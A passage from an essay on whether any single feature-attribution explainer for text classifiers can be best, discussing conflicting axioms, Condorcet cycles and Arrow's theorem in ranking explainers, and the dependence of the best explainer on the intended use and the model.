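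Axioms can also conflict with each other. Harbecke discusses one that requires a text's scores for a class to add up to the probability of that class, and proposes another that requires a word's scores to add up to zero over all classes. If two classes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the scores have to total 1 under the first axiom and 0 under the second. This conflict is easy to avoid. If the scores for each class instead add up to the change in its probability from a baseline, as they do with integrated gradients, the changes for the two classes cancel out and the total is zero under both axioms.

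### Why averaging does not settle the matter

An explainer that loses some tests might still win overall. But suppose three metrics rank explainers A, B and C as follows:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric 1 | A | B | C |
| Metric 2 | B | C | A |
| Metric 3 | C | A | B |

Explainers A, B and C all have a mean rank of 2, so mean rank does not identify a best one. A majority vote across the metrics does not either, because A beats B on two of the three metrics, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

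Such cycles occur in real benchmarks. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark that records the accuracy, running time and output length of language models, not explainers, on 57 exam subjects. They treated each metric as a voter and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Another weakness of mean ranks is that they depend on which other methods are compared. I ranked the plain gradient, LIME, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and SHAP on the four faithfulness metrics that Dhaini and colleagues reported for film reviews. LIME and integrated gradients tie, with a mean rank of 2.75. Without DeepLIFT, LIME leads with a mean rank of 2.25 against 2.5. If the plain gradient is removed instead, integrated gradients leads with 2.0 against 2.25. The scores of LIME and integrated gradients are the same in all three comparisons. Gordienko and colleagues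 found reversals of this kind in 44 of their 57 subjects after adding a single model.

No rule for combining rankings avoids every problem of this sort. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- it always produces a consistent overall ranking;
- it puts one option above another if every voter does;
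- no single voter decides everything;
- the order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids Arrow's theorem, but it requires a common scale. In Atanasova and colleagues' results for film reviews, the choice of scale can decide whether random scores beat Shapley sampling. The result for the toy review also depends on how error is measured. All three lists of scores tie on mean absolute error, but the compromise has the lowest mean squared error. If one-word deletions were given more weight, occlusion would have the lowest absolute error.

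Averages can still be meaningful despite these difficulties. Across all the combinations of models, metrics and subjects that Gordienko and colleagues tried, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. Cycles almost never occurred with three accuracy metrics, but with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, only 81% of rankings were consistent. Averages are therefore safer when the metrics measure nearly the same thing. This gives some support for averaging several tests that use planted words, but much less for averaging faithfulness, plausibility and speed.

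When no option beats all the others, they recommend reporting a shortlist: the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. In the example above, A, B and C would all be on the shortlist, and an explainer that lost to each of them would be left off.

### The case for a best explainer

Theorems about worst cases may have little bearing on practice. The no-free-lunch theorems for machine learning show that no learning algorithm beats another on average over all conceivable problems, yet transformers dominate language processing because real problems have a lot in common. Real text classifiers, and the questions people ask about them, may have a lot in common too. One explainer could then win on every realistic test, even though someone could construct a test that it loses. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory allows for this, since the training data or the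 learning algorithm might give real models a helpful structure.

Words may also interact much less in most texts than they do in the toy review. If a classifier's output is close to a sum of separate contributions, d(f, G) is close to zero. Several explainers would then give nearly the same scores, and the best one would be whichever needs the least compute. The low agreement between explainers on DistilBERT is evidence against such weak interaction, though poor approximations could account for some of the disagreement.

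Tests with planted shortcuts offer a more concrete reason for optimism. The gradient's L1 and L2 norms scored best on all of Bastings and colleagues' two-token tests on BERT, and they might still do so if researchers planted dozens of other shortcuts. The theorems do not rule this out, because these tests all measure the same ability, which is finding the tokens that decided the class.

For a fixed use, a best explanation can certainly exist. Han and colleagues point out that once someone has chosen the neighbourhood, the error measure and the type of simple model, the best explanation is simply the one with the smallest error. Bilodeau and colleagues go further and suggest skipping the explainer and querying the model directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model is sensitive to one feature. With n queries at random points, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects real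 sensitivity with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here δ is how far the feature may move, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, and L is the most the output can change per unit of change in the feature. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92%. Testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 queries for a probability above 90%. For text, one extra run of the classifier is enough to find out whether deleting a particular word would change a decision.

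I think this argument holds for a stated use, and it leaves open whether one explainer could do best on every realistic test of one kind. It does not show that an explainer could come first on every reasonable test. The conflict in the toy review doesn't depend on strange inputs, since a moderator might well want to know the effect of deleting one word from a post and also of deleting two. The comparisons of existing explainers also produced conflicting winners on ordinary datasets.

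Even so, some explanations are worse than others for every purpose. If an explainer gave "great" and "superb" negative scores, its predictions would be worse than occlusion's for all three deletions. Tests can therefore rule out poor explainers even when no explainer does best on all of them.

### Best for which use, and for which model

Stating what an explanation will be used for helps because it settles what the explanation is meant to show. Suppose an explanation of the toy review names only "great". Its sufficiency is 0, the ideal value for this classifier, because "great" alone keeps the output at 0.9. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, a poor result, because the output stays at 0.9 without "great". The explanation is therefore right if it is meant to show that "great" was enough, but not if it is meant to show that the classifier needed the word.

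Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that many conflicts between metrics are of this kind. They prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, these metrics do not measure a single quantity with different amounts of error. Requiring an explanation to be faithful does not settle what it claims, which altered inputs bear on that claim, or how to combine the results. These choices have to be based on the explanation's intended use.

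Their main example is consumer credit, where American lenders must give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal. The official guidance requires these reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, so a merely plausible reason is not enough. But it does not require any one method of choosing them. A lender may compare an applicant with the average of those who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants, and the two baselines can produce different reasons. Specifying what an explanation will be used for can therefore rule out many explainers and still leave more than one.

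Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper from a leading machine-learning conference in July. They argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, developing methods before agreeing on what the methods should achieve and how to judge them. Two of them also worked on the no-free-lunch theorem. They had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing new methods, 56% as claiming to evaluate faithfulness, and only 11% as giving any formal definition of their goal.

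They argue that each evaluation should state the task, the people it serves and what counts as success, rather than rely on a single universal benchmark. Automatic metrics should then be tested on whether they predict how well people do at that task.

One objection is that deep learning made rapid progress long before anyone had a good theory of it, so explainers might too. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that anyone could see deep learning's predictions becoming more accurate, whereas research on explanations has no such signal of progress. That is true of the field as a whole, but less true of narrow tasks. Bastings and colleagues, for example, could tell whether an explainer found a planted word without first settling what an explanation is. Ranking explainers therefore requires a clear definition of the task at hand, but not agreement across the whole field on what an explanation is.

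A claim that one explainer is best also has to name the model. Elangovan and Ting (2026) make this argument about stability in *Position: Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays, then measured how much each network's explanations from before a later stage of training overlapped with its explanations for the same images afterward. An overlap of 1 means that the highlighted areas did not change. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

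| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3's explanations look most stable with one explainer, and DenseNet201's with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that any claim that a network's explanations are stable should name the explainer and be based on at least two explainers with different mathematical foundations.

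Their results support that conclusion about networks, but they do not show that the better explainer depends on the network, because LayerCAM has the higher overlap for all three. A high overlap is also not always good. The networks changed between the two stages, so a faithful explanation may have had to change too.

Bastings and colleagues' planted tests are direct evidence that the better explainer for a text classifier depends on the model. On average, LIME beat the gradient's L2 norm on the LSTM but lost to it on BERT.

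*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful and stable across models. For example, if "great" and "superb" usually appear together, training the same kind of network twice may produce two equally accurate classifiers, one that relies mainly on "great" and one that relies mainly on "superb". A faithful explainer would then have to rank the two words differently for each classifier.
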